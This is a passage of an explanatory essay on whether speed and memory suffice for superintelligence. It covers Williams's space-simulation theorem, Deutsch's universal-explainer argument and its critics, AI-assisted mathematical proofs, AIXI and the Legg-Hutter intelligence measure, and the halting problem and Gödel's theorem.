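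Theorists wanted to know how much memory any computation needs, even one that seems to need all its intermediate results. A machine never needs more than about *t* squares of tape for *t* steps. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that memory of order *t* divided by log *t* is always enough. For a trillion steps, that saves a factor of about 40. Most experts thought a much better bound was impossible, and nobody found one for 50 years.

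Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine with a fixed number of tapes can be done in memory of order √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, this is about six million bits, or less than a megabyte, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the machine.

The proof starts by cutting the *t*-step run into blocks of *b* steps. A tape head can move at most *b* squares during a block, so to redo one block a simulator needs only the machine's state and a few stretches of tape, each as some earlier block left it. Those earlier blocks depend on still earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree, with the last block at the root and up to about *t*/*b* levels below it. Working through the tree in the obvious way takes about *b* bits for every level, or about *t* bits in total, so it saves no memory.

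Williams avoided this with an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently devised for evaluating trees. It uses the same *b* bits of workspace at every level, even though that space is already full. In a simplified version of the trick, a memory cell holds a number that the program will need later. The program can add a second number to the cell, use the sum, and then subtract the second number to get the original back. Each level then adds only about log *b* bits, so the total is roughly *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*. This total is smallest when the two terms are balanced, at *b* of about √(*t* log *t*).

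Saving memory this way makes the computation vastly slower, because the work at each block grows exponentially with *b*. For the trillion-step run, *b* is about six million, and 2 to the power of six million is a number with nearly two million digits, so nobody will run a superintelligence this way. But the theorem shows that memory need not grow in proportion to the length of a computation, so modest memory does not in principle rule out long calculations. Williams also uses it to prove that some problems solvable with *n* bits of memory take nearly *n*² steps on any multitape machine. In that sense memory is a more powerful resource than time, and a fast machine cannot always make up for having little memory.

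Williams does not know whether the theorem extends to ordinary computers, which can access any address in memory directly. It does extend to programs whose pattern of reads and writes is easy to work out in advance, though this takes slightly more memory. The arithmetic inside a neural network mostly fits that description, since the order of its operations hardly depends on the text it is processing.

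Programs that use random numbers are harder to run in little memory, because Williams's method recomputes each block many times and would need the same random numbers every time. Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (November 2026) builds on new counting algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic to show that memory of order *t*/√(log *t*) is enough for both randomised and quantum machines. For a trillion steps, that reduces memory only about sixfold. The difficulty matters little for current AI, whose "random" choices usually come from a formula that can reproduce the same sequence from a short starting number.

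### A machine that only looks things up

Stored answers can replace thinking, but only when there are few enough cases to store. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of someone who has memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers and so never needs to multiply them. Chess programs similarly use tables of perfect play that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion of them, in about 18 terabytes. No grandmaster can match the tables in those endings, though the tables contain no ideas about chess. But each added piece multiplies their size by more than a hundred, so tables for all 32 pieces would be far too large to store.

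The philosopher Ned Block described the same kind of machine for conversation in 1981. Its programmers write down every conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each reply, it picks one that matches the whole exchange so far. Such a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the people who wrote the list.

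The list would be impossibly long even for a brief chat. Suppose the judge types 100 words, or about 500 characters. At one bit of information per character, the judge could plausibly type any of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, different messages. The machine's replies add nothing to the count, because it needs only one reply to each message. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would run out after roughly 50 words. This is a low estimate, because the judge may also type nonsense, which the machine would have to answer as sensibly as a person would.

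Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), allows for a much longer exchange of up to 10²⁰ bits, which would need a lookup table of around 10 to the power of 10²⁰ entries. That number is enormous but finite, so a finite-state machine could in principle hold the conversation. Aaronson concludes that a sceptic can't use computability to show that computers will never pass the Turing test. The sceptic would have to claim that any program that passes needs an astronomical amount of time or memory, or would take an astronomical effort to find. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it.

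Size may also matter to whether the machine would be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the test while understanding nothing. According to Aaronson, several writers have replied that a giant table of answers would indeed understand nothing, but could never exist. A program small enough to exist could not store every answer in advance, so to explain how it passes the test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, because it makes having a mind depend on how fast the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation.

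No theory of the mind is needed to support the narrower claim that a compact program must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A model with a few terabytes of parameters can store only a tiny fraction of the possible 100-word messages, yet it gives sensible replies to messages nobody has written before. Some of these replies may come from shallow patterns and others from a working grasp of the subject, and it is impossible to tell which from the model's size alone.

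## Whether more speed and memory are enough for deeper understanding

Speed and memory let a mind carry out longer calculations, but people disagree about whether they would let it understand more. The physicist David Deutsch thinks they are the only advantages a superintelligence could have over us. On this view, it could never have an idea that people were unable to grasp. Bostrom's notion of quality superintelligence assumes instead that some minds think better than others in ways that extra time alone would not make up for.

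### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made the case in the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A forum thread, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, reproduces the main passages along with readers' objections, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, pressed him on it in an interview. The argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain can run any program, given enough time and memory.
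2. People can extend their time and memory as far as any other mind can, using pencils, computers or additions to the brain.
3. People are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can explain.
4. Any other mind can therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can make up the difference.

The claim about programs rests on Turing's 1936 theorem that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine once its tape holds a description of that machine. A person with a pencil can do the same by looking up each rule and writing down the result, so a sufficiently patient person could do any calculation a computer can. Someone in the thread objects that people can wipe a computer and load a new program but can't do this to a brain, some of whose structure may be fixed from birth. This doesn't affect calculation, since people can follow a program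 on paper without installing it in their heads, but it might affect understanding.

Extending people's time and memory is harder than Deutsch makes it sound. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking, but nobody knows how to do this yet. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a brain kept gaining artificial parts, those parts would eventually do nearly all the thinking and the biological brain would become superfluous. Deutsch could be right that people can keep up, but only because he would still call this mostly artificial mind a person.

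Deutsch's argument depends mostly on the claim that people are universal explainers. He defends it against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something else, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the Greek goddess Persephone.

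The last step of Deutsch's argument needs more support, because something people can't explain may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch therefore needs a reason to think that people differ from chimpanzees in kind, and that nothing could differ from people in the same way.

Deutsch's reason is that some abilities arrive in a jump and then cannot be extended. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, while ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Another system might be more convenient, but it could not write whole numbers that ours cannot. Deutsch thinks explanation works like this, and that humans have already made the jump. He calls it a "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, and he allows that there could be other levels of universality, though he knows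 of no good argument for them.

### A dog that thinks very fast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that speed is the less interesting kind of superiority. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more profound that he found hard to describe. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version, which has a clearer test: however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess.

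Deutsch would probably agree about the dog but deny that it tells us anything about people. In the interview he described animals as running very sophisticated programs supplied by their genes, without creating explanations of their own. A dog caught in a bush shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment in order to escape. He thinks even an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made the necessary changes to its neurons, though he considers the project highly immoral. Vinge similarly remarked in passing that a cleverly rewired dog might be a different matter.

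Patel suggested that if cats have a limited kind of creativity, human creativity might also be limited, just less so. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump at the handle, which looks like a small invention. Deutsch replied that a program for jumping onto branches could produce the same behaviour, and that the next cat in the same position would do the same thing.

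Watching animals doesn't easily settle this question. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, and many people took this as a sign of insight. In 2016 researchers reported that wild crows of the same species routinely bend twigs to make tools, which makes Betty's hook look more like an inherited habit. But an inherited habit that works on unfamiliar wire is more flexible than a fixed routine, so the case doesn't clearly favour Deutsch either.

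Bostrom also uses animals to explain what a quality superintelligence would be. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, such a system could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things people already do. Bostrom points to differences between people as well. Some people with normal hearing can't recognise or hum a simple tune, apparently because their brains lack the right circuits. If evolution had left all of us without some other circuit, we might not know what we were missing.

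Deutsch answered this in a conversation with Patel, using the example of someone born without the part of the brain that love requires. That part works by sending signals and changing the levels of chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it, and the person would then be able to love. The same would apply to a tune-deaf person's ability to hear tunes. This is a good argument that no ability is permanently tied to one kind of hardware. But the tune-deaf person would need a new part running a new program, and could not gain the ability just by thinking faster or taking more notes.

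Bostrom's view is closer to Deutsch's than the contrast between them suggests. He distinguishes what a mind can do now, its *direct reach*, from what it could do after building other minds, its *indirect reach*. He thinks speed, collective and quality superintelligences have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. If people could create them too, we might eventually be able to do everything a superintelligence can, though perhaps only by building one.

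### Truths that are closed to us

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave Rees's worry a more exact form. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. The property may still be quite ordinary. Monkeys, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist.

McGinn argued that people cannot understand whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. We know experiences through introspection and neurons through observing brains, but neither shows us how the two are connected. Reasoning from what we observe in the brain only gives us more physical concepts, so we never reach the one that would explain the connection. A mind built differently might find the connection obvious. Bostrom has similarly speculated that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, and that philosophy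 makes slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it.

Deutsch would probably reply that anyone can declare a problem insoluble. He told Patel that somebody could equally claim a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting a prepared script. A claim that something is impossible deserves attention only if it explains why. For undecidable questions, a proof gives that explanation. But Deutsch says an undecidable function in the laws of physics would not prevent us from understanding those laws. Physicists would write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, though they couldn't calculate its values.

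This argument works against Rees, who only raised a possibility, but less well against McGinn, who explains why he thinks the answer is out of reach. The weakest part of his explanation is the claim about reasoning. Physicists reasoned their way to curved spacetime, which nobody has seen. McGinn's answer is that such ideas extend concepts we already get from perception, and that extending those concepts can never get us from neurons to experience. That may be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it in advance.

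Yampolskiy has a shorter argument for a similar conclusion. He argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has more. By that standard, nobody could understand a large data centre, which can store more bits than all the synapses in a brain. Engineers can understand one because they know the principles and don't need to keep every state in mind.

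### Thirty-two million years of arithmetic

Much of Deutsch's argument depends on what people could do *in principle*. An H100 chip does 10¹⁵ operations in one second. A person doing one operation per second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to repeat them. Eight billion people could finish in a day and a half if the work divided perfectly among them, but if each person made one mistake per million operations, the result would contain a billion mistakes.

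Deutsch told Patel that when he says people can run "any" program, he sets aside limits of speed and memory, and that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a very long list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe. He considers these limits uninteresting because better hardware can push them back. They matter a great deal for Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, which concern what a mind actually does. By those definitions, a person who could not catch up with a chip until the year 32,000,000 does not match it.

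Even a person who finished the computation might not understand the result. Searle argued that a program could pass the Turing test while understanding nothing. His example was a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Many philosophers reply that the person and the book together understand Chinese. A commenter in the forum thread applies this reply to Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, which Deutsch likes to quote. If the understanding belongs to the pair, the person doesn't have it until the important results are back in the person's brain and available for reasoning.

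Adding up the whole numbers from one to a million shows what speed and memory can leave out. A clerk could do 999,999 additions, which would take between eleven and twelve days at one per second. Someone else might notice that the first and last numbers make 1,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and so on for 500,000 pairs. That gives 500,000,500,000 in under a minute. If the task changes to adding only the even numbers, the clerk has to start again, while the other person can see that there are 250,000 pairs that each make 1,000,002.

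A person can therefore carry out the steps without understanding them. Understanding shows in what the person can do when the question changes. Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise, and one reader in the thread defends him by noting that he treats computing and explaining as separate abilities. But Turing's theorem then supports much less of the argument than it first appears to. It guarantees that people can do the clerk's work, but not that they could find or follow every shortcut another mind might see.

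An example from the same thread illustrates the gap between carrying out steps and understanding them. A five-year-old can learn every logical operation that a computer chip performs, and so could carry out each step of its working, but an adult who tried to explain semiconductor physics to that child would fail. The child might learn it after growing up, which fits Deutsch's view, but people don't grow up into superintelligences.

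### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter tried to separate speed from intelligence by imagining a mind in a simulated world. If the mind and its world both speed up equally, nothing changes for the inhabitants. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to what it can do with the same information. If only the world speeds up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

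Extra computing power also helps only if the mind's way of making decisions uses it well. Some methods keep improving with more time, but many level off. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it would not play any better by thinking a million times faster.

Hutter also asks whether a program that gives the same answers as another, but more efficiently, is more intelligent. He doesn't settle the question, and such cases make it hard to draw a clean line between speed and quality. Suppose two clerks each put a million name cards in alphabetical order. One looks through the whole remaining pile for the next name every time, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts small piles and merges them two at a time, which takes about 20 million. The first clerk would have to work 25,000 times faster to keep up. Both end up with the same pile,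 but working out that merging is better takes intelligence, and in practice it helps more than a great deal of extra speed.

Deutsch could correctly say that anyone can learn in ten minutes how to merge piles, but whether people could learn *every* better method is disputed.

Hutter comes closest to Deutsch when he considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. If it does, and people are already close to it, a superintelligence would only be faster and better informed, and we could follow what it did by recording it and playing it back in slow motion. Hutter can't rule this out, but he doubts that we are so close to the limit, because people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without being any faster. He sees no good argument that the series ends with us.

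In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain with far more neurons could do. He starts from what he calls *computational irreducibility*. Adding up a million numbers has a shortcut, but for many systems the only general way to find out what happens is to run every step. Brains cope because even these systems contain "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and Wolfram thinks concepts and scientific laws are the pockets people have found.

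A bigger brain could hold more concepts at once. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, and a larger mind might use millions. It could say in one word what takes us a nested phrase, and its larger working memory would let it nest phrases more deeply. It might also control machines with too many moving parts for us. Wolfram's example is the quadcopter, which people could not fly until digital controllers took over most of the work. He also thinks a bigger brain could spot analogies between distant fields that we can't, because no human brain can now hold the basics of every field.

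Parts of Wolfram's essay fit Deutsch's view. Wolfram says that once he has understood most advanced abstractions, they don't feel different in structure from simpler ones, and that many programming ideas that once seemed impossibly abstruse now "just take education". He also thinks no brain, however large, could get past irreducibility, so a bigger one would still run out of shortcuts somewhere. But he suspects that finding the way between some pockets of reducibility takes more ability than education can supply. Talking to a much bigger brain might be like being a dog that catches the occasional "sit" or "fetch" in a conversation about philosophy, though the larger mind could probably give us a rough version suitable for a five-year-old. All of this is informed speculation, since the essay reports no experiments on larger brains.

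### Following proofs that machines found

Mathematics is a better test than the comparison with dogs, because a proof can be correct whether or not anyone understands it. Proof checkers such as Lean check every step mechanically. If a machine produced a proof that passed Lean's check but that no mathematician could ever understand, it would look very much like a truth beyond human understanding.

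In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how many prime numbers there are below a given size. The Lean community has verified the proof. In his account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge combined two ideas and picked a promising setting for them, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. He was astounded by the amount of mathematics in the proof, which was far more than he had expected as a student.

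At a crucial point in the account, Claude proposed repeating a certain construction √*X* times, where *X* is the length of the sum. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" His reaction bears directly on Deutsch's claim, because a step he had not seen coming seemed inevitable once he saw it, as good explanations often do. He also expects others to simplify the whole argument enormously, and soon.

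In the same autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain problems take exponential time to solve. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed it, is helping to organise an independent review. He told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". When people solve a problem, they also pass on how they thought about it, which Impagliazzo considers often more valuable than the solution. He expects AI to do most of the solving from now on and people to do the checking and explaining, though that may change as soon as next year as AI advances.

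Neither mathematician describes a step that people have tried hard to understand and failed. Alpöge couldn't keep up while the proof was being found, which suggests a difference in speed and perhaps in inventiveness, but he could follow its key idea afterwards. Impagliazzo complains that an explanation is missing, but one may still be possible. These cases therefore fit Deutsch's view slightly better than McGinn's. But both accounts come from leading specialists within weeks of the results, and Alpöge contributed to the proof he was describing.

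### Where the disagreement lies

Deutsch and his critics can agree that a dog that thought faster would still be a dog, that people can imitate any computer given enormous amounts of time, and that a brain with the right additions could do whatever another mind does. They disagree about whether explanation has a final threshold, as computation does, and whether people have crossed it. Turing could prove that a universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine because he had an exact definition of a machine. Nobody has a definition of explanation exact enough for a similar proof, so Deutsch's third premise remains a conjecture.

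One kind of evidence against Deutsch's view would be a theory that a machine uses successfully but people cannot learn to use, even with years of study, good notes and patient teaching from a machine. The test would be whether they can handle a changed question, which the clerk with the even numbers could not. Deutsch's view would survive if more time and better notes kept improving their answers. But if their answers stopped improving while the machine kept answering correctly, a lack of speed or memory would be a poor explanation for the difference.

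Experiments of this type are easier to run on AI systems, because researchers can give the same program a hundred times as many steps and see which failures go away. The scores of the agents described earlier barely rose between six hours and twelve, which is a hint that some failures remain. Deutsch could fairly object that those agents were never universal explainers.

Until recently there was no way to look for truths that people can't understand, because the only sign of one would be our own confusion. A superintelligence could reveal such truths by getting things right for reasons we couldn't follow. But each time mathematicians turn a machine's proof into something a graduate student can learn, Deutsch's conjecture passes a test it could have failed. The Riemann proof will be an early test if Alpöge is right about how quickly other people will simplify it.

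## An ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, and the questions even it cannot answer

A machine with unlimited speed and memory could play perfect chess by working through every possible game. It still could not drive a car, because nobody has written down exactly what problem a driver has to solve. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) concluded from examples like these that unlimited computation does not make AI trivial. He proposed an exact statement of the missing problem and an ideal agent, AIXI, that solves it. AIXI is the best-understood model of what increasing speed and memory would lead to, but it also has definite limits.

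### How AIXI decides

AIXI acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. AIXI's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime, and it starts with no information about how the environment works.

The ideal reasoner begins with every computer program that could be running the environment, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with far more weight than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 as an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

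AIXI then drops every program whose output doesn't match what has happened so far. If a light has gone on, off, on, off, AIXI keeps both "alternate forever" and "alternate a million times, then stay on", but it gives the second less weight because that program takes more bits to write down.

The last step is planning. A policy is a rule that picks an action after any possible history. For every policy *p*, AIXI adds up the future reward it would earn under each surviving program *q*, multiplied by that program's weight:

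value of *p* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

Here ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest value, observes the result and repeats the process. It needs no separate instruction to experiment, because an unfamiliar action has a high value whenever the information it might bring is likely to increase later reward.

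Solomonoff proved that the predicting half of this method learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the process that generates a sequence of bits, the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most about 350, even over an endless sequence. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

### A score for intelligence, worked through

Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, turned this theory into a measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

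Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where Υ is the score, π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale where no environment pays more than 1 in all.

Suppose an agent has a box with two buttons and makes ten presses, with a reward of 0.1 for each successful press. In world A the left button always works, and in world B the right one does. In world C the left button works on odd-numbered presses and the right button on even-numbered ones. If the programs for these worlds are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

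An agent that reasons as AIXI does presses left first, because A and C together outweigh B by five to two. If the press fails, only B remains, and the agent presses right from then on. If the press is rewarded, A outweighs C by four to one, so the agent presses left again and learns from the result which of the two worlds it is in. It wastes at most one press in each world. Its score is 1/4 × 1.0 + 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.9, or about 0.419.

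| Agent | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Reward in world C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as AIXI does | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.419 |
| Tries right first, then learns in the same way | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.400 |
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.219 |

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the quantity the score measures. But it doesn't do best in every environment. In world B, the agent that tries right first beats it.

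Hutter gives a harsher example, in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In one environment the first button leads to heaven, and in another the second one does. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has any evidence of which environment it is in. Similarly, an agent looking for the one correct 20-bit code may have to try about a million wrong ones. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI cannot make up for a missing observation, just as the doctors could not make up for the missing patients.

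Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every agent, even one that only ever presses one button, is Pareto optimal when the comparison covers all computable environments. The case for AIXI therefore depends on the weighted average and on whether the weights are sensible.

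### Versions that could run

AIXI has to determine which programs would have produced its history. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can separate them from programs that are merely slow. A real computer could approximate AIXI by running more programs for longer, but it would have no general way to tell how close the approximation was. The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the score into a practical test by trying agents on a random sample of environments with a time limit.

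Hutter also described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. It first searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. For each decision, it runs all of these programs for *t* steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXI*tl* would always follow a program that output an enormous estimate every time.

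AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any program that stays within the limits and can justify its estimates in this way, but it is far too slow to use. There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, the length of about twelve typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs. Even if each program took only one step, a chip that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need 40 million years to make a single decision. The search through the proofs would take even longer.

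Any method that finds explanations by trying every program needs about 2ⁿ steps to find one that is n bits long. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, combined this with an estimate that the whole universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. A search of that size could not be sure of finding a pattern that takes more than about 400 bits to describe. Real learners do better by building on what they already know. Making ten discoveries of 100 bits each, one after another, takes about ten times 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while finding all 1,000 bits at once takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

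Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* of 2002 changes the weights instead. It penalises slow programs as well as long ones, by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. A 20-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, counts as 60 bits. A 50-bit program that runs for 32 steps counts as 55, so it has 32 times the weight. Under AIXI's rule, the shorter program would have a billion times the weight of the longer one. The speed prior makes the predictions computable, but less accurate when the true explanation is short and slow. Genewein and colleagues still consider such versions impractical.

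In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a program as *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on the tasks it faces. For a chess computer with three minutes on its clock, this is the program that wins most often within that limit, even if it sometimes misses the best move. A program that always found the best move but needed a century would run out of time and lose every game.

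A bounded-optimal program always exists for a computer with fixed memory, because the computer can hold only a finite number of programs. AIXI*tl* isn't bounded-optimal, since it uses 2^*l* times as many steps as the programs it matches. Finding the bounded-optimal program could be extremely hard, and the program would change with the machine and the tasks. But bounded optimality is a more useful ideal than AIXI for a real superintelligence, which has to run on physical hardware. Such a system could fall far short of AIXI and still use its hardware much better than people use their brains.

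### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

AIXI's definition fits on one line, but no computable program nearly as short can predict nearly as well, even with unlimited time and data. Legg proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* in 2006.

For any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although the sequence comes from a program hardly longer than the predictor itself. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses "the same as last time" gets every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong. A predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

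This limit applies only to predictors that must learn every such sequence. Legg also showed that some predictors can learn particular sequences far more complex than themselves. The sequence that defeats a predictor is built using an exact copy of it, so it is more like a well-informed opponent than a law of nature. A fairly short learning program might still learn nearly everything that matters to people, though there would always be simple-looking sequences it could not learn.

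### Objections to the ideal

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defenders of AIXI reply that a fixed-length interpreter lets any general-purpose language imitate any other, so enough evidence will outweigh the difference. But a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 10³⁰, and even one bit can matter. If a different language described world B in 2 bits and world A in 3, the agent that tries right first would score 0.413 and the agent that tries left first 0.406.

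Leike and Hutter's 2015 results make this objection much stronger. An unlucky choice of language can make AIXI give so much weight to worlds where experiments are punished that it never experiments, and so never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective because it depends on the language.

Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to measure intelligence by decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. In their example of missing patients, the simplest guess is that the 300 who never reported back did as well as the others, which would put the recovery rate at 60 per cent. The records support that figure no more than they support 42 or 72. Hutter defends Occam's razor by arguing that a reasoner has to start with some weights, and that no other rule is general enough to supply them in every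 situation. This explains why AIXI needs such a rule, but it is not evidence that the world is simple.

AIXI also cannot include itself in its model of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory allows for other universal agents. Hutter recognised a related difficulty for agents with bodies. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery runs flat, and by then it is too late to learn about charging. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes.

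Finally, the score averages performance over all computable worlds, but any real system faces only particular ones. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system could beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI is certain to win only once the set is broad enough. They take from the score the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, with AIXI at the upper end, rather than treating it as a literal measurement. The objections weaken that idea less than they weaken any exact score.

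### Why no program can solve the halting problem

AIXI cannot be computed because that would require determining which programs never finish. A short proof shows that no general method can do this.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input, it always prints either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Write a new program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary uses the checker to find out what that program does when its input is its own text. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
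3. Run Contrary on its own text. If the checker prints "stops" for this case, Contrary loops forever. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so there is no perfect checker.

Legg's argument about predictors uses the same trick of doing the opposite of whatever a program predicts. The proof assumes nothing about the checker's speed or memory, so increasing either would not help.

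The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but it does not identify any particular program whose behaviour must remain unknown. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. There are almost 17 trillion rule tables of this size, and the longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

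Some single cases of the halting problem are as hard as famous problems. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis, which the Lean community has verified, therefore shows that this machine runs forever. The undecidability of the halting problem doesn't rule out such discoveries. A superintelligence could be far better than people at settling individual cases without ever having a method that settles them all.

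### Gödel's theorem and what people can prove

Kurt Gödel had proved a closely related result in 1931. For any list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can check and that never leads to a contradiction, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms.

The halting problem shows why, at least for axioms that prove only truths. Suppose the axioms could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it runs forever. A computer could then decide whether any given program stops by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found the one it needed. But no computer can decide this for every program, so some program runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does.

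Such programs can be small. Stefan O'Rear built a Turing machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but no one can prove this from the axioms alone.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds must be more than machines, because people can see the truth of statements that a given set of axioms cannot prove. Hutter calls Penrose's version clever and nearly convincing, but thinks it has loopholes. The usual reply is that a person can be sure of the unprovable statement only by being sure that the axioms are consistent, and people have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege's axioms seemed sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1901. A machine could also add the consistency of its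 axioms as a new axiom, as people do, but the new set would have its own unprovable statement.

### Can anyone decide whether a machine is intelligent?

The halting problem also limits what a program can find out about other programs. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, covers any property that depends only on the output a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that no method can decide for every machine whether it is intelligent, or whether it will harm people.

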